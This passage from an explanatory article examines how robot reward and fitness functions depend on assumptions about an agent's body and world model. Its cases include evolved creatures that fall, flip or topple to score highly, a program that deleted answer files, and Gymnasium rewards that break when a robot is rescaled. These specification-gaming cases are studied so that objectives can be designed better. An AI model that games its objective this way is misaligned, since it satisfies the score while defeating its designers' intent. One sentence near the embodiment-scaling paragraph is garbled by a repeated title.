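# Objectives that presuppose an agent's body or its description of the world

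## What an objective takes for granted about the agent and its world

In artificial intelligence and robotics, an objective is any rule that scores outcomes or behaviour for an agent or for a process that designs agents. One kind is the fitness function, which an evolutionary algorithm uses to choose which candidates reproduce. Another is the reward function, which returns a score at each time step as a learning agent trains. A third is the utility function, which assigns a number to each state or outcome in an agent's model of the world. People usually write these rules in terms of things they expect to stay the same, such as a foot, an upright torso, a block, an atom or a fixed list of variables. But engineers change agents' bodies, and agents revise their models. After such a change, the objective may have no defined value, or it may keep producing numbers that measure something its author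 did not intend.

### One reward on three bodies

Suppose an engineer wants a four-legged robot to stand on its hind legs and chooses the simplest reward that seems to fit, which gives one point for every time step in which neither front foot touches the ground. The robot then learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions from what it observes, that collects as many points as it can. This works fairly well because, in most postures, a quadruped that keeps both front feet off the ground has to put its weight over its hind legs.

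A six-legged robot given the same reward can raise its front pair of feet a few centimetres, stand on the other four with its back level, and collect every point. *Unitree Go2 quadruped hits the road with new wheels* (Oitzman, 2024) describes the Go2-W, a version of the four-legged Go2 with a wheel in place of each paw. The Go2-W has no front feet to touch the ground, so depending on how the programmer wrote the check, the program either stops with an error or awards the point at every step, even if the robot is parked with its motors off.

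The three robots differ in morphology, meaning which parts the body has, how big they are and how they join. Embodiment is a wider term that also covers sensors and actuators. The wording of the reward stayed the same, but what "front foot" referred to changed from robot to robot. The reward also depends on an ontology, the set of states, objects and variables in which the robot's software describes the world. Nobody can compute the score unless that description includes feet, the ground and contact between them.

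Working rewards for this task contain many more such terms. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, needed a known reward on which to test a method for learning rewards from human preferences. For a Go2 standing up on its back feet they wrote:

r = −2.5 (z − 0.6)² − 0.5 (‖f − 1.2‖² + ‖h‖²) − 10⁻⁶ ‖ω‖² − 10⁻² ‖v‖²

Here z is the height of the torso, f the heights of the two front feet, h the heights of the two hind feet, and ω and v the torso's angular and linear velocity. The best possible score is zero, which the robot gets by holding still with its torso at 0.6, its front feet at 1.2 and its hind feet on the floor. The formula has no term for a middle pair of legs, so nothing they did would directly change the score.

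UniLab, a software library of simulated robot-training tasks, has its own version of the stand. Its code defines a penalty for any front foot that touches the ground, but UniLab's *Locomotion* documentation does not list that penalty among the default terms. The listed terms include torso height, orientation, hind-foot contact, target angles for the front legs, knee clearance and left-right symmetry of the hind legs. Adding terms to guide learning towards a goal, called reward shaping, makes the task easier to learn, but each added term brings its own assumptions about the body. The documentation offers the task for the footed Go2 but not for the wheeled Go2W.

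### Three failures

A change of body can break such a reward in three ways, which need separate names because they call for different repairs.

The wheeled robot's objective contains a term that refers to nothing in the new setting. Someone has to redefine the term or drop it.

With a changed measure, the term still refers to something, but the resulting number measures a different quantity. The reward correctly detects that the six-legged robot's front feet are in the air, but this is no longer good evidence of rearing up, as it was on four legs. Programming conventions can produce the same failure. The UniLab code identifies the front feet as positions 0 and 1 in a list of foot sensors and the hind feet as positions 2 and 3, which is right only because UniLab lists the sensors in the order front-left, front-right, rear-left, rear-right. If a six-legged robot's sensors are listed from front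 to back, positions 2 and 3 hold the middle pair, so a reward meant to keep the hind feet down rewards keeping the middle feet down instead.

Finding the parts by name makes the objective depend on how they were labelled. In LeggedGym-Ex, a framework for training legged robots, the user supplies text such as "foot", and any body part whose name contains that text counts as a foot, according to the framework's *legged_robot_config.py* documentation. If the file describing a wheeled robot calls its wheels "wheel", the search finds nothing and the referent is missing. If the same robot's file was adapted from a footed model and kept the old names, every wheel counts as a foot. The framework's reward for the time feet spend in the air, meant to encourage a proper stride, would then reward the robot for lifting its wheels off the ground.

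A milder fault is a constant that no longer suits the body, even though every term still refers to what it should. UniLab sets the target torso height at 0.53 and computes the height reward as exp(−|0.53 − height| / 0.1), which is 1 at the target. A double-scale robot standing perfectly has its torso at 1.06 and gets a height reward of about 0.005. It would score far higher in a crouch. A half-scale robot fares worse. Its torso is at 0.265 when it stands perfectly, and the code ends any attempt in which the torso is below 80 per cent of the target after the first hundred steps. Xie and colleagues chose 0.6 for the same model of robot, so even for one body the target depends on the pose a particular author has in mind.

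Engineers know about this. The LeggedGym-Ex guide to adding a new robot puts the comment "Adjust for your robot" beside the target standing height. How much adjustment a reward needs varies a good deal, though. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) describes *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025)

The researchers used a single reward for all the generated robots in a collection called GENBOT-1K. It averages the joint and foot terms over however many joints and feet a robot has. One set of coefficients worked for every body, and the researchers changed four of them for the humanoids only to improve the style of the gait. Averaging lets the reward handle different numbers of feet, but it still assumes that every robot has at least one.

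### A test for invariance

An objective that is meant to carry over to a new body should depend on what happens in the world, not on which body caused it. The survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) describes moving a task between robots similarly: the task objective may stay fixed while morphology, sensing and dynamics change, and the new robot should preserve the intended "environment-level outcome". The survey's notation also shows why this is difficult. The reward is a function of a state that includes the robot's own configuration, so a new body changes the set on which the reward is defined.

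The idea can be made exact. Let b be a body and S_b the set of its states, including anything else the reward reads, such as motor torques. Let w_b be a map that takes each of those states to an outcome in the world, and let R_b(s) be the score that the objective gives to state s on body b. The objective is invariant over a class of bodies if there is one function u, the same for all of them, such that

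R_b(s) = u(w_b(s)) for every body b in the class and every state s in S_b.

An equivalent check, which is easier to use, is that any two states leading to the same outcome must get the same score, whether they are on the same body or different ones. If this holds, u(outcome) is the shared score. Otherwise, u would need two values for one outcome, which no function can have. The front-feet reward fails this check. A quadruped standing on all fours and a six-legged robot standing with its front pair of legs raised both have the outcome "back level, standing still", but the first scores 0 and the second scores 1.

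The equation is stricter than some uses require. When a policy is being chosen for a fixed body, only the objective's ranking of outcomes matters, so a rescaling that preserves the ranking may do no harm. But co-design, in which a program optimises a robot's body and controller together, involves comparing scores between bodies, so the scores must be comparable across them.

Whether an objective passes the test depends on how outcomes are defined. UniLab's height reward passes, with the exponential formula as u, if an outcome is the height of the torso in metres, but it fails if an outcome is "standing at full height". Both definitions are reasonable, since someone who wants a camera level with a tabletop cares about metres, while someone who wants a robot to stand up does not. If outcomes are detailed enough to include the whole body, every objective passes trivially. Passing also doesn't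 show that an objective is good, because a reward that is always zero is invariant too.

A well-chosen reward term can presuppose less about the agent's body. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) reports that quadrupeds learned to walk on either their front or their rear legs after the researchers added a single reward term for the body's pitch, its nose-up or nose-down tilt. Such a term doesn't depend on feet. A six-legged robot would earn nothing from it for raising its front pair of legs while its body stayed level, and a wheeled robot has a pitch too, although the experiments covered only quadrupeds. The term still presupposes a front and a back, which a robot with legs arranged in a ring lacks. For walking on the rear legs, training also began with the robot already upright, so the starting pose contributed to the result.

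"Back level", "metres" and "pitch" are themselves terms in some ontology. This is easy to overlook with robots because the engineer has a simulator that describes every body in the same coordinates. An agent that replaces its model of the world may have no such common description. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) examined that case, in which a goal defined over the states of an old model (the movements of atoms, say) may not be well defined in the new one. He treated the agent's possible sensor and motor signals as "fixed properties of our agent's embodiment" and left the replacement of sensors or motors for others to consider. He therefore changed the description and kept the body fixed, which is the reverse of the roboticist's problem. He also noted that a utility function defined only on sensory inputs avoids the problem of a changed model, but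 such a function would not avoid the problem of changed sensors.

### How this differs from specification gaming

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective without achieving what its author wanted. It can happen without any change to the agent's body. For example, the original quadruped could earn the full front-feet reward by rolling onto its back and holding all four feet in the air. UniLab guards against something like this by ending the attempt when the robot tips too far upside down.

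A failure comes from a change of body or world model, rather than from specification gaming, if it would vanish with the body and world model held fixed. The six-legged robot's easy points vanish when the reward goes back to a quadruped, but the trick of lying on its back remains. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many cases in which evolutionary algorithms satisfied a fitness function as written but not as intended. In one, an algorithm that repairs programs had to fix a faulty sorting routine, and its fitness function counted the tests a program passed. It produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because nothing in an empty list is out of order. In another, a program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to it and its peers. Both cases are specification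 gaming, even though the fitness function in the second referred to answers that no longer existed, because the program itself had deleted them and no new body or world model was involved.

Some cases are borderline, such as the evolved creatures that scored as jumpers by growing tall and toppling over. Evolution designed their bodies as well as their behaviour, and the change of body was the exploit. Holding the body fixed would stop creatures from growing tall, but one already built tall could still score by toppling over.

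The distinction matters because fixing one problem can make the other worse. If an engineer stops a quadruped from gaming its reward by adding conditions on its knees, joint angles and leg symmetry, the reward becomes better for that quadruped but harder to use on any other robot.

### Why the failure is silent

A missing referent sometimes causes an error. UniLab's code reads foot sensors by position, so it would crash on a robot that has none. If code instead gathers the feet by name and then checks whether any of them is touching the ground, an empty list produces the answer "no" without an error, for the same reason that the empty list passed as sorted. Taking the mean over an empty list of feet gives an undefined value, which soon spreads through the total and gets noticed.

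Other conveniences make the problem even harder to notice. When UniLab's code adds up the reward, it skips any term whose name is missing from its table of reward functions, and it raises a negative total to zero. If the penalties outweigh everything else on a particular body, the robot gets zero reward at every step, which looks much like a robot that hasn't learned anything yet. The LeggedGym-Ex guide warns that mismatched indices in the robot's observations cause "silent training failures", and a reward that finds feet by index is open to the same mistake.

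A changed measure or an unsuitable constant raises no error, because every value involved is a valid number. The six-legged robot with its front feet in the air would pass the item "Rewards are being computed" on the guide's checklist for a new robot. Its training curve would also look excellent, because the learning algorithm increases whatever reward it is given. To find the fault, someone has to compare the score with something independent of it, for instance by watching the robot.

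## Evolved creatures and fitness functions that name a body part

Researchers who evolve simulated creatures have often had to watch them to find out how they earned a high score. The algorithms start with random coded descriptions of creatures, build each creature in a physics simulator and score it with a fitness function. They then produce the next generation by copying, combining and randomly altering the descriptions of the high scorers. When a description covers the body as well as the controller, nobody knows in advance which parts a creature will have or how tall it will be, but the fitness function still has to score it.

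### Falling instead of walking

Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved creatures of this kind in 1994. Their bodies were made of connected blocks, and small neural networks set the torque at each joint. To evolve creatures that could move over land, Sims scored average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues report that he hoped for limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, the creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving.

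Taller bodies scored higher because they travelled farther when they fell. A rigid, uniform column of height H that pivots about its foot and lands flat moves its centre of mass forward by H/2. Over ten seconds, that is an average speed of H/20 per second, so a 10-metre column scores 0.5 metres per second and a 20-metre column scores 1 metre per second. A decent walker can beat this one-off gain if the body's size is fixed, but the gain can keep increasing if the body can keep growing.

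Sims let each creature collapse before scoring began. He ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the centre of mass settled at a stable minimum height. Without friction, nothing pushes a falling body sideways, so its centre of mass drops straight down and the creature gains no distance by falling. This fix names no body part and applies to any creature that has weight and a floor to rest on. However, a column with a broad, flat base is already stable, so it could stand through the settling period and gain distance by pushing itself over afterwards.

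*Evolved Virtual Creatures* also shows creatures that competed for control of a green cube, along with "bloopers" in which Sims had discovered unexpected methods of cheating. A creature's score in the contest depended on the distance from the cube to the nearest point on the creature's surface. The rule didn't specify a body part, but a tall creature could still do well by toppling onto the cube, so Sims made taller creatures start further back.

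Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and early 2000 and met a related trick, which they describe in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. In most runs they used a creature's centre of mass as its position. Some creatures began tightly folded and then unfolded in one direction, which moved the centre of mass without any travelling. Taylor and Massey also tried scoring creatures by how far the least-moved body part had travelled. Under that rule, an unfolding creature with one end still in place would score nothing, and neither would a column that toppled about its foot.

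However, whichever fitness function they used, there often seemed to be a way to score highly without producing the behaviour they wanted. They thought a more careful specification could presumably exclude every undesired behaviour, but writing one conflicted with their aim of generating creatures from a high-level description.

### Krčah's jumpers

Peter Krčah, working with a different simulator, bred creatures to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. According to Lehman and colleagues, this produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally it also produced a tall tower that had a high centre of gravity without moving.

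The score is the sum of two quantities:

greatest height of the centre of gravity = its height at the start + its greatest rise after that

For one body in one starting pose, the height at the start is a constant, so the rule would have worked well enough for training a controller on a finished robot. It failed because the algorithm could also change the body. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes co-design as two nested searches. The inner search looks for the best controller for a given body, the outer search looks for the best body, and both maximise the same fitness function. In Krčah's experiment, a search over controllers could only increase the rise, but a search over bodies could increase the starting height directly, as happened with the tower.

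Krčah then tried to close the loophole by scoring the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A static tower now earned nothing, because its bottom block stayed where it was. But some of the new creatures were extremely tall, and their scores were nearly ten times higher. When Krčah watched them, he saw that each had a few large blocks, something like a head, on top of a long thin pole. Instead of jumping, the creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up into the air.

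A pole of length L that topples about its foot gains nothing, because the foot stays on the floor. If it turns right over and lands on its head, the block that began lowest is about L above the ground. The heavy head helps because a body in the air turns about its centre of gravity. When that is near the top, the light foot swings through almost the whole length of the pole while the head drops. If the tenfold gain is relative to the earlier 7 cm jumps, the new scores were around 70 cm, which a pole about 70 cm long could reach. The centre of gravity ends up lower than it started, whereas a jump raises it.

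The phrase "the block that began lowest" referred to the same block throughout, but that block's height was good evidence of a jump only while the creature stayed upright. Flipping over, unlike the tower, doesn't require a new body. A 15 cm creature that flipped over could lift its bottom block by up to 15 cm and outscore a real 7 cm jump. Evolving the body made flipping score far higher, because every extra centimetre of pole added about a centimetre to the score.

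### Scoring the lowest point of the whole body

A different rule scores the greatest height that the creature's lowest point reaches, whichever body part is lowest at each moment. Sims had used this rule for jumping in 1994, and a number of simple jumpers evolved.

The table applies the three rules to three made-up creatures. The centre of gravity is halfway up the jumper's 15 cm body, halfway up the tower's 70 cm body, and 60 cm up the heavy-headed pole.

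| Creature | Greatest height of centre of gravity | Greatest height of the block that began lowest | Largest gap under the whole body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm creature that jumps 7 cm | 14.5 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
| 70 cm tower that never moves | 35 cm | 0 | 0 |
| 70 cm pole that somersaults | 60 cm | about 70 cm | about 0 |

The jumper ranks first only in the last column. The pole might score a little for the moment when its kick lifts it off the floor, but nothing for its length.

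To see why, let hᵢ(t) be the height of the lowest point of part i at time t, and let k be the part that was lowest at the start. The two rules are

marked block: max over t of hₖ(t)

whole body: max over t of [min over i of hᵢ(t)]

The lowest part of the body is never higher than part k, so the whole-body score can't exceed the marked-block score. The difference comes from moments when part k is high and some other part is lower, as in a somersault.

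The order of the two operations also matters. If the program found each part's greatest height during the test and then took the smallest of those heights, a hoop-shaped creature could score about its own diameter by rolling. Each section of its rim would reach the top in turn, even though the creature never left the ground.

A fitness function can be exploited even if it covers whatever parts a creature has. Krčah's centre-of-gravity rule and Sims's measure of distance to the cube both covered every part, and both rewarded tall bodies. Krčah's rule takes an average, so a high part can make up for a low one, and Sims's counts only the part nearest the cube. The whole-body jumping rule works better because its score depends on the lowest part, so a creature can't raise the score by extending one part while another stays on the floor.

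Even so, this rule can fail, for example when a creature starts above the floor. Qiu, Yang and Cygan (2026), in *Reset Dependence Is Embodied*, trained walking controllers for 100 evolved bodies and started each body with its lowest point 15 to 25 cm above the floor. That did no harm in their experiment, which rewarded forward speed. Under the whole-body jumping rule, however, a creature that did nothing would score 15 to 25 cm before it landed, at least twice as much as Krčah's real jumpers. The scoring would have to wait until the creature had come to rest.

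A creature could also score by pulling up its feet. If a heavy body stands on light legs 70 cm long and folds them away in a tenth of a second, it falls only about 5 cm in that time. For an instant there is a gap of nearly 65 cm beneath it, although its centre of gravity has never risen. Neither Sims nor Krčah is known to have evolved such a creature, but the rule allows it. Sims had an alternative measure, the average height of the lowest part over the whole test, which would cut the reward to less than 2 cm in a ten-second test. Requiring the centre of gravity to be above its starting height at the same moment would rule out the trick.

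The rule also needs a list of the creature's parts, and some of those parts may be useless. In Krčah's system, mutations could shrink a body part but never delete it, and one swimming creature had a tiny leftover "fin" on its back. If a limp leftover part trailed beneath a jumping creature, it would count as the creature's lowest point and reduce its score, even if the rest of the body jumped well.

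Some failures come from faults in the simulator, and rewording the objective would not fix them. When Sims evolved jumpers, some of them knocked the corners of two body parts together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. The rule measured their height correctly, but the physics was wrong. The choice of body can also make the physics worse, as Nick Cheney and colleagues found when they evolved soft robots for distance travelled. Their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, and the robots shrank to just a few cells. Between steps the bottom cells sank into the ground, the simulator pushed them out again, and the robots vibrated across the floor. Cheney's team raised the minimum body size, increased the damping at the ground and changed how the program calculated the time step.

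### Walking on elbows, and other changes to working robots

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, kept the body fixed and evolved only the gait. They wanted a six-legged robot to have many different gaits to try after it was damaged. Working in simulation, their algorithm filled an archive with the fastest gait it could find for each combination of six numbers, one per leg. Each number was the share of time that the leg touched the ground, rounded to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The finished archive held gaits for about 13,000 of the 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations.

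The algorithm filled the combination with six zeros, which the team had assumed would stay empty because a robot could hardly walk without putting a foot down. A video showed the robot on its back, walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. The program ignored the first few tenths of a second of each run, so the contact the robot's feet made before it flipped over did not count.

Lehman and colleagues list this under "Unexpected, Yet Valid, Solutions", which they distinguish from results that subvert the experimenter's intent. That seems right, because the robot did travel and the archive was meant to provide variety. A gait that doesn't use any of the six feet could help a robot whose feet are damaged.

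Elbow walking is a borderline example of an objective that presupposes a body. The robot had the same body throughout, and "foot" referred to the same six feet. Its posture changed, and so the assumption that a robot with no feet on the ground can't be walking no longer held. The wording also played a part. Cully and colleagues describe the six numbers as contact by each leg, whereas Lehman and colleagues specify the foot of each leg. The two descriptions are equivalent for an ordinary gait, but an elbow walker's legs touch the ground while its feet do not. If the measure had counted contact by any part of the leg, the gait would have had a different place in the archive.

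In the next stage of the experiment, the researchers changed the real robot's body by damaging it. The robot tried the most promising gait in the archive, measured its speed with an onboard depth camera, revised its predictions for similar gaits and tried another. It stopped searching when a gait reached more than 90 per cent of the highest speed it still predicted for any gait. With one leg missing, the robot reached a median speed of 0.21 metres per second, compared with 0.04 for a standard hand-designed gait. With two legs missing, it reached 0.17, compared with 0.05.

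One of the archive's six numbers now described a missing leg. This did little harm, because those numbers only organised the search, while the robot judged each gait by its speed, which can be measured without reference to any particular leg. The results were much the same when Cully and colleagues organised the archive by body orientation instead, or by six descriptors drawn at random from a list of 63.

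Lehman and colleagues also describe a robot arm that had to move a small box to as many different places on a table as possible. The researchers disabled its gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box clumsily. The algorithm found a way to hit the box so that the box forced the gripper's fingers apart and lodged between them. The arm could then carry it to a wide range of positions.

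Lehman and colleagues put this case under "Unintended Debugging", together with exploited faults in software and hardware, because it undermined the experimenters' intent to study an arm that couldn't grasp. The case is encouraging as a test of the objective, because the score depended on where the box went and meant the same thing before and after the change to the gripper. The experimenters' mistake was about the body. They had stopped the gripper from moving itself, but the box could still move it.

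A simulated arm called OSCAR-6 gave a similar result in the 1990s, when a bug the researchers did not know about had disabled its main motor. The arm still reached its targets by turning its elbow slowly away and whipping it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot. Evolution took five times as long as before, but reaching the target was still a sound measure of success.

### How common the failure is

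Lehman and colleagues' collection doesn't show how often simple fitness functions fail. Its organisers asked for stories on digital-evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes that they call a "greatest hits" collection. People sent in results that had surprised them, and nobody counted the experiments in which a simple fitness function worked. The ordinary scientific literature is biased the other way. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers usually report their final, successful experiments as if they had run no others, so many broken fitness functions never appear in print. They think a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select is probably the most common source of surprise in the field. This opinion is informed by long experience, but they proposed surveying practitioners because there were no figures on how common the problem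 is.

The basic failure still occurs. Meek, Tallent and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Robot*, evolved controllers for a soft two-legged robot in a two-dimensional simulator. The fitness function measured the change in the average horizontal position of all the body's points from the start of the test to the end. Many of the early robots simply fell over in the right direction. Later generations made small refinements to how the robot fell and which part triggered the fall, and the algorithm struggled to find anything better.

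The researchers had fixed the body before these runs, so this specification gaming involved no change of body. The trick Sims saw therefore doesn't depend on creatures growing tall, although taller creatures gain more from it. The repair was also less general than Sims's. Meek and colleagues tracked the heights of the robot's legs and centre of mass and penalised robots that had fallen, which ties the fitness function to a body with legs. The next robots pushed themselves along with a single actuator. This was real locomotion, but the researchers had hoped for coordination between several parts. After they adjusted the controller, it took 64 generations to evolve a robot that jumped its way to the end of the platform using three actuators together.

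Recent evidence on evolved bodies concerns a different fault from tall creatures falling to gain distance. Qiu and colleagues took 100 bodies from an earlier evolutionary experiment and examined a common training rule that ends an attempt when the torso drops too low. When the limit was half the torso's starting height, the ranking of the bodies had a correlation of only 0.21 with their ranking when there was no limit. Random variation between training runs would have left the correlation at about 0.89. All the bodies have a torso, so the rule can be applied to each of them, but the height it sets doesn't suit them all. With the limit at 20 per cent of the starting height, the 28 shortest bodies could lie flat on the floor without triggering it. Any similar comparison of bodies must also settle where to set such limits, including recent work in which language models propose the designs.

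## Posture limits, effort costs and size in locomotion rewards

Torso-height limits are also part of the walking tasks researchers most often use to test learning algorithms. Gymnasium, a software library from the Farama Foundation, includes the four-legged Ant, the two-legged Walker2D, the one-legged Hopper and a Humanoid. According to the foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, hundreds and perhaps thousands of academic papers have used this family of tasks, although the robot models are unrealistic and date from around 2012. The tasks' rewards are short enough to check term by term.

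### The terms of the reward

Farama Foundation's *Ant* documentation gives a reward for each time step that amounts to

r = 1 (if healthy) + v − 0.5 ‖a‖² − 0.0005 ‖F‖²

Here v is forward speed in metres per second, a is the list of eight motor commands (each between −1 and 1), and F is the list of contact forces on the body.

The program calculates the speed term by dividing the forward displacement of one part of the body by the length of the time step. By default it uses part number 1, which is the torso on the Ant but may be something else on another robot. Users with their own robot can name a different part.

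To earn the healthy bonus, the Ant must also keep its torso between 0.2 and 1.0 metres high. Outside that range, it loses the bonus and the episode ends, so it loses all later reward. In Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* documentation, the height limits are 0.8 and 2.0 metres, and the torso must tilt by less than 1 radian (57 degrees). In the foundation's *Hopper* documentation, the height must be above 0.7 metres, with no upper limit, and the tilt must be less than 0.2 radians (11 degrees). The Ant has no tilt limit, so it counts as healthy on its back if its torso is at a permitted height.

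A tilt limit works for both large and small robots, but it assumes a particular posture. A two-legged robot built like a bird carries its trunk level, 90 degrees from upright. It would exceed the Walker2D and Hopper tilt limits at the first step unless its model file defined the level trunk as zero tilt.

The control cost does not refer to any body part, but its weight depends on the body. The weight is 0.5 for the Ant and 0.001 for the Walker2D and the Hopper. The term penalises the command sent to the motor, and the torque that a command of 1 produces depends on the motor settings in the model file. On a robot whose commands are target joint angles, the same formula would not measure effort.

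The Ant's contact cost hardly depends on size, but only because clipping discards most of the information about force. The program clips each of 78 force and torque values to between −1 and 1 before squaring it, so the cost can't exceed 0.039 per step. The Ant weighs 0.91 kilograms, which puts about 2.2 newtons on each foot when it stands. This is already above the clipping limit, so a much heavier robot would have about the same contact cost.

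### Doubling every length

If an engineer doubles every length in the Ant's model, including its starting height, the torso starts at 1.5 metres, above the 1.0-metre limit. Gymnasium randomly varies the starting height by up to 0.1 metres, which isn't enough to bring the torso back into range, and the robot would fall only about a centimetre in the first step of 0.05 seconds. So the episode ends after one step, and the robot gets no healthy bonus.

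| Task | Starting height | Permitted height | Doubled robot | Half-size robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.75 m | 0.2 to 1.0 m | starts at 1.5 m, ends at once | starts at 0.375 m, continues |
| Walker2D | 1.25 m | 0.8 to 2.0 m | starts at 2.5 m, ends at once | starts at 0.625 m, ends at once |
| Hopper | 1.25 m | above 0.7 m | starts at 2.5 m, continues | starts at 0.625 m, ends at once |

The doubled Hopper's episode continues because there is no upper height limit. But the lower limit of 0.7 metres is 56 per cent of the original robot's starting height and only 28 per cent of the doubled robot's, so the larger robot can sink much further before the program treats it as fallen.

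Farama Foundation, the maintainer, advises users to set the height range for each robot. Its examples are 0.48 to 0.68 metres for ANYmal B, a four-legged robot, and 0.195 to 0.75 metres for the smaller Go1. The smaller robot has the higher upper limit, so the ranges don't scale consistently with size. The control weights in the two examples, 0.001 and 0.05, are also far below the Ant's 0.5.

### How fixed weights change the trade-off

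Doubling the height limits along with the robot's size would let the episode continue, but the balance between the reward terms would still change because speed and effort grow at different rates.

A swinging leg behaves roughly like a pendulum, so stride time grows with √(L/g), where L is leg length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Stride length grows with L, so the natural speed, which is stride length divided by stride time, is proportional to √(gL). A robot built at twice the scale that walks in the same style therefore goes about 1.41 times as fast.

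If a body of length L is scaled up with the same proportions and material, its mass is proportional to L³. The horizontal distance between a joint and the weight it supports is proportional to L, so the torque needed to hold a posture against gravity is proportional to L⁴. Doubling every length therefore multiplies this torque by 16. The torques needed to swing the legs grow by the same factor if the gait stays dynamically similar.

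The effect on the reward depends on the motors. Suppose the original Ant walks at 1 metre per second with commands of typical size 0.05. The squares of its eight commands add up to 0.02, and the control cost is 0.01. The table leaves out the small contact cost and assumes the engineer has doubled the height limits.

| Robot | Typical command | Speed term | Control cost | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
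| Original Ant | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.99 |
| Doubled, same motors | 0.80 | 1.41 | 2.56 | −0.15 |
| Doubled, motors 8 times as strong | 0.10 | 1.41 | 0.04 | 2.37 |
| Doubled, motors 16 times as strong | 0.05 | 1.41 | 0.01 | 2.40 |

An Ant that rests with its motors off scores 1 per step as long as its torso stays within the limits. The original Ant scores more by walking, but the doubled Ant with the same motors scores more by resting, even though it can still walk. A learning algorithm would probably settle on resting, and someone looking only at the result might conclude that the larger body can't walk.

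If torque grows with the motor's volume, motor strength increases by a factor of 8. The control cost is then four times as large but still negligible. If motor strength instead increases by a factor of 16, the commands and the control cost stay the same, and only the speed term changes relative to the fixed bonus of 1.

Other tasks fix the speed itself. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, adapted from a Google DeepMind task, sets a standing height of 1.4, a walking speed of 1 and a running speed of 10. If a humanoid reached that running speed, one half its size running in the same style would reach only 7.1.

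### Ratios without units

The problem comes from using absolute units such as metres, seconds and newtons, so one fix is to divide each quantity by a property of the body measured in the same unit. The Ant's height limits then become 27 and 133 per cent of its starting height, which an Ant twice the size satisfies as easily as the original.

The usual ratio for speed is the Froude number, v²/(gL). A walker that vaults over a straight leg of length L moves along an arc, which requires an acceleration of v²/L towards the foot. Gravity can supply at most g, so the foot stays on the ground only if v²/(gL) is no more than 1. People usually change from walking to running well before that, at about 0.5. If L is the Ant's starting torso height, the Ant has a Froude number of 0.14 at 1 metre per second, and the doubled Ant has the same Froude number at 1.41 metres per second.

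A similar ratio for effort is the cost of transport, the energy used divided by weight times distance travelled. In a gait of the same style, energy grows as L⁴, weight as L³ and distance as L, so size cancels. But the ratio is undefined for a robot that stays in place, so it is awkward as a score for each time step. Dividing each joint's torque by body weight times leg length avoids that problem.

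Psychologists have found that people use a measure of this kind. In *Perceiving Affordances* (1984), William Warren asked short and tall men to judge which stairs they could climb without using their hands. The tall men accepted higher steps, but both groups put the limit at about 0.88 of their own leg length, close to the limit Warren calculated from the mechanics of the body. That is a step of about 70 centimetres for legs of 80 centimetres, and about 84 for legs of 95. "A stair the agent can climb" therefore refers to different stairs for different bodies, although the ratio that defines it stays nearly the same.

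Ratios don't suit every purpose. A small hospital robot with an excellent Froude number may still deliver medicine late.

The duration of a test can also favour one size. Sims's falling columns averaged H/20 metres per second over ten seconds, where H is the column's height. Dividing this speed by √(gH) leaves a score that still grows with √H, so a column four times as tall scores twice as much. To remove the advantage, the test's duration would also have to increase in proportion to √H.

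### Bodies without legs

The Froude number has no units, but calculating it requires a body length L, such as leg length. A snake has no legs, so someone has to choose another length, and that choice can change the ranking. For example, a snake-like robot 2 metres long and 5 centimetres thick might move at 0.5 metres per second, the same speed as a walking robot with 30-centimetre legs. The walker's Froude number is 0.085. The snake's is 0.013 if L is its length and 0.51 if L is its thickness, so it ranks either below the walker or far above it.

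Wheels cause a different problem. A robot that rolls at 3 metres per second on wheels at the ends of its 30-centimetre legs has a Froude number of about 3, which would be impossible for a walker. The robot still has a speed and a leg length, and gravity still acts on it, but its legs aren't swinging, so the limit that gave the number its meaning doesn't apply.

A program that designs bodies could also exploit the ratio. Dividing by leg length rewards short legs, so a creature that pushed itself along on its belly with centimetre-long stumps could score very highly. Dividing by a quantity every solid body has, such as volume, also works for bodies without legs, but the program could still change the score by changing the body's size.

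The cost of transport transfers better between bodies, because a snake, a walker and a wheeled robot all have weight, use energy and cover distance. The designer must still choose which energy to count. Mechanical work at the joints excludes the heat a motor produces while holding a leg still, but battery consumption includes that heat and may also include the energy used by the onboard computer.

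### Rewards in training on many bodies

Researchers who train one controller for many robots face these choices directly. In *One Policy to Run Them All*, Bohlinger, Czechmanowski and colleagues (2024) introduced URMA, a neural network that can control robots with different numbers of joints. They trained it on 16 robots: nine quadrupeds, five humanoids, a two-legged robot and a hexapod. The robots range in weight from the Petoi Bittle, at 0.2 kilograms, to the humanoid Talos, at 93.3 kilograms.

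All 16 robots have the same 14 reward terms. Two of them reward the robot for matching a commanded velocity, which replaces the Ant's reward for going as fast as possible. The other 12 are penalties. Half of the 14 coefficients are the same for every robot:

| Same coefficient for all 16 robots | Coefficient tuned per robot |
|---|---|
| vertical velocity | matching the commanded velocity |
| tilt of the body | matching the commanded turning rate |
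| joint angles near their limits | rate of tilting |
| walking height | distance of joints from their normal angles |
| collisions | joint accelerations |
| time feet spend in the air | joint torques |
| left-right symmetry | rate of change of commands |

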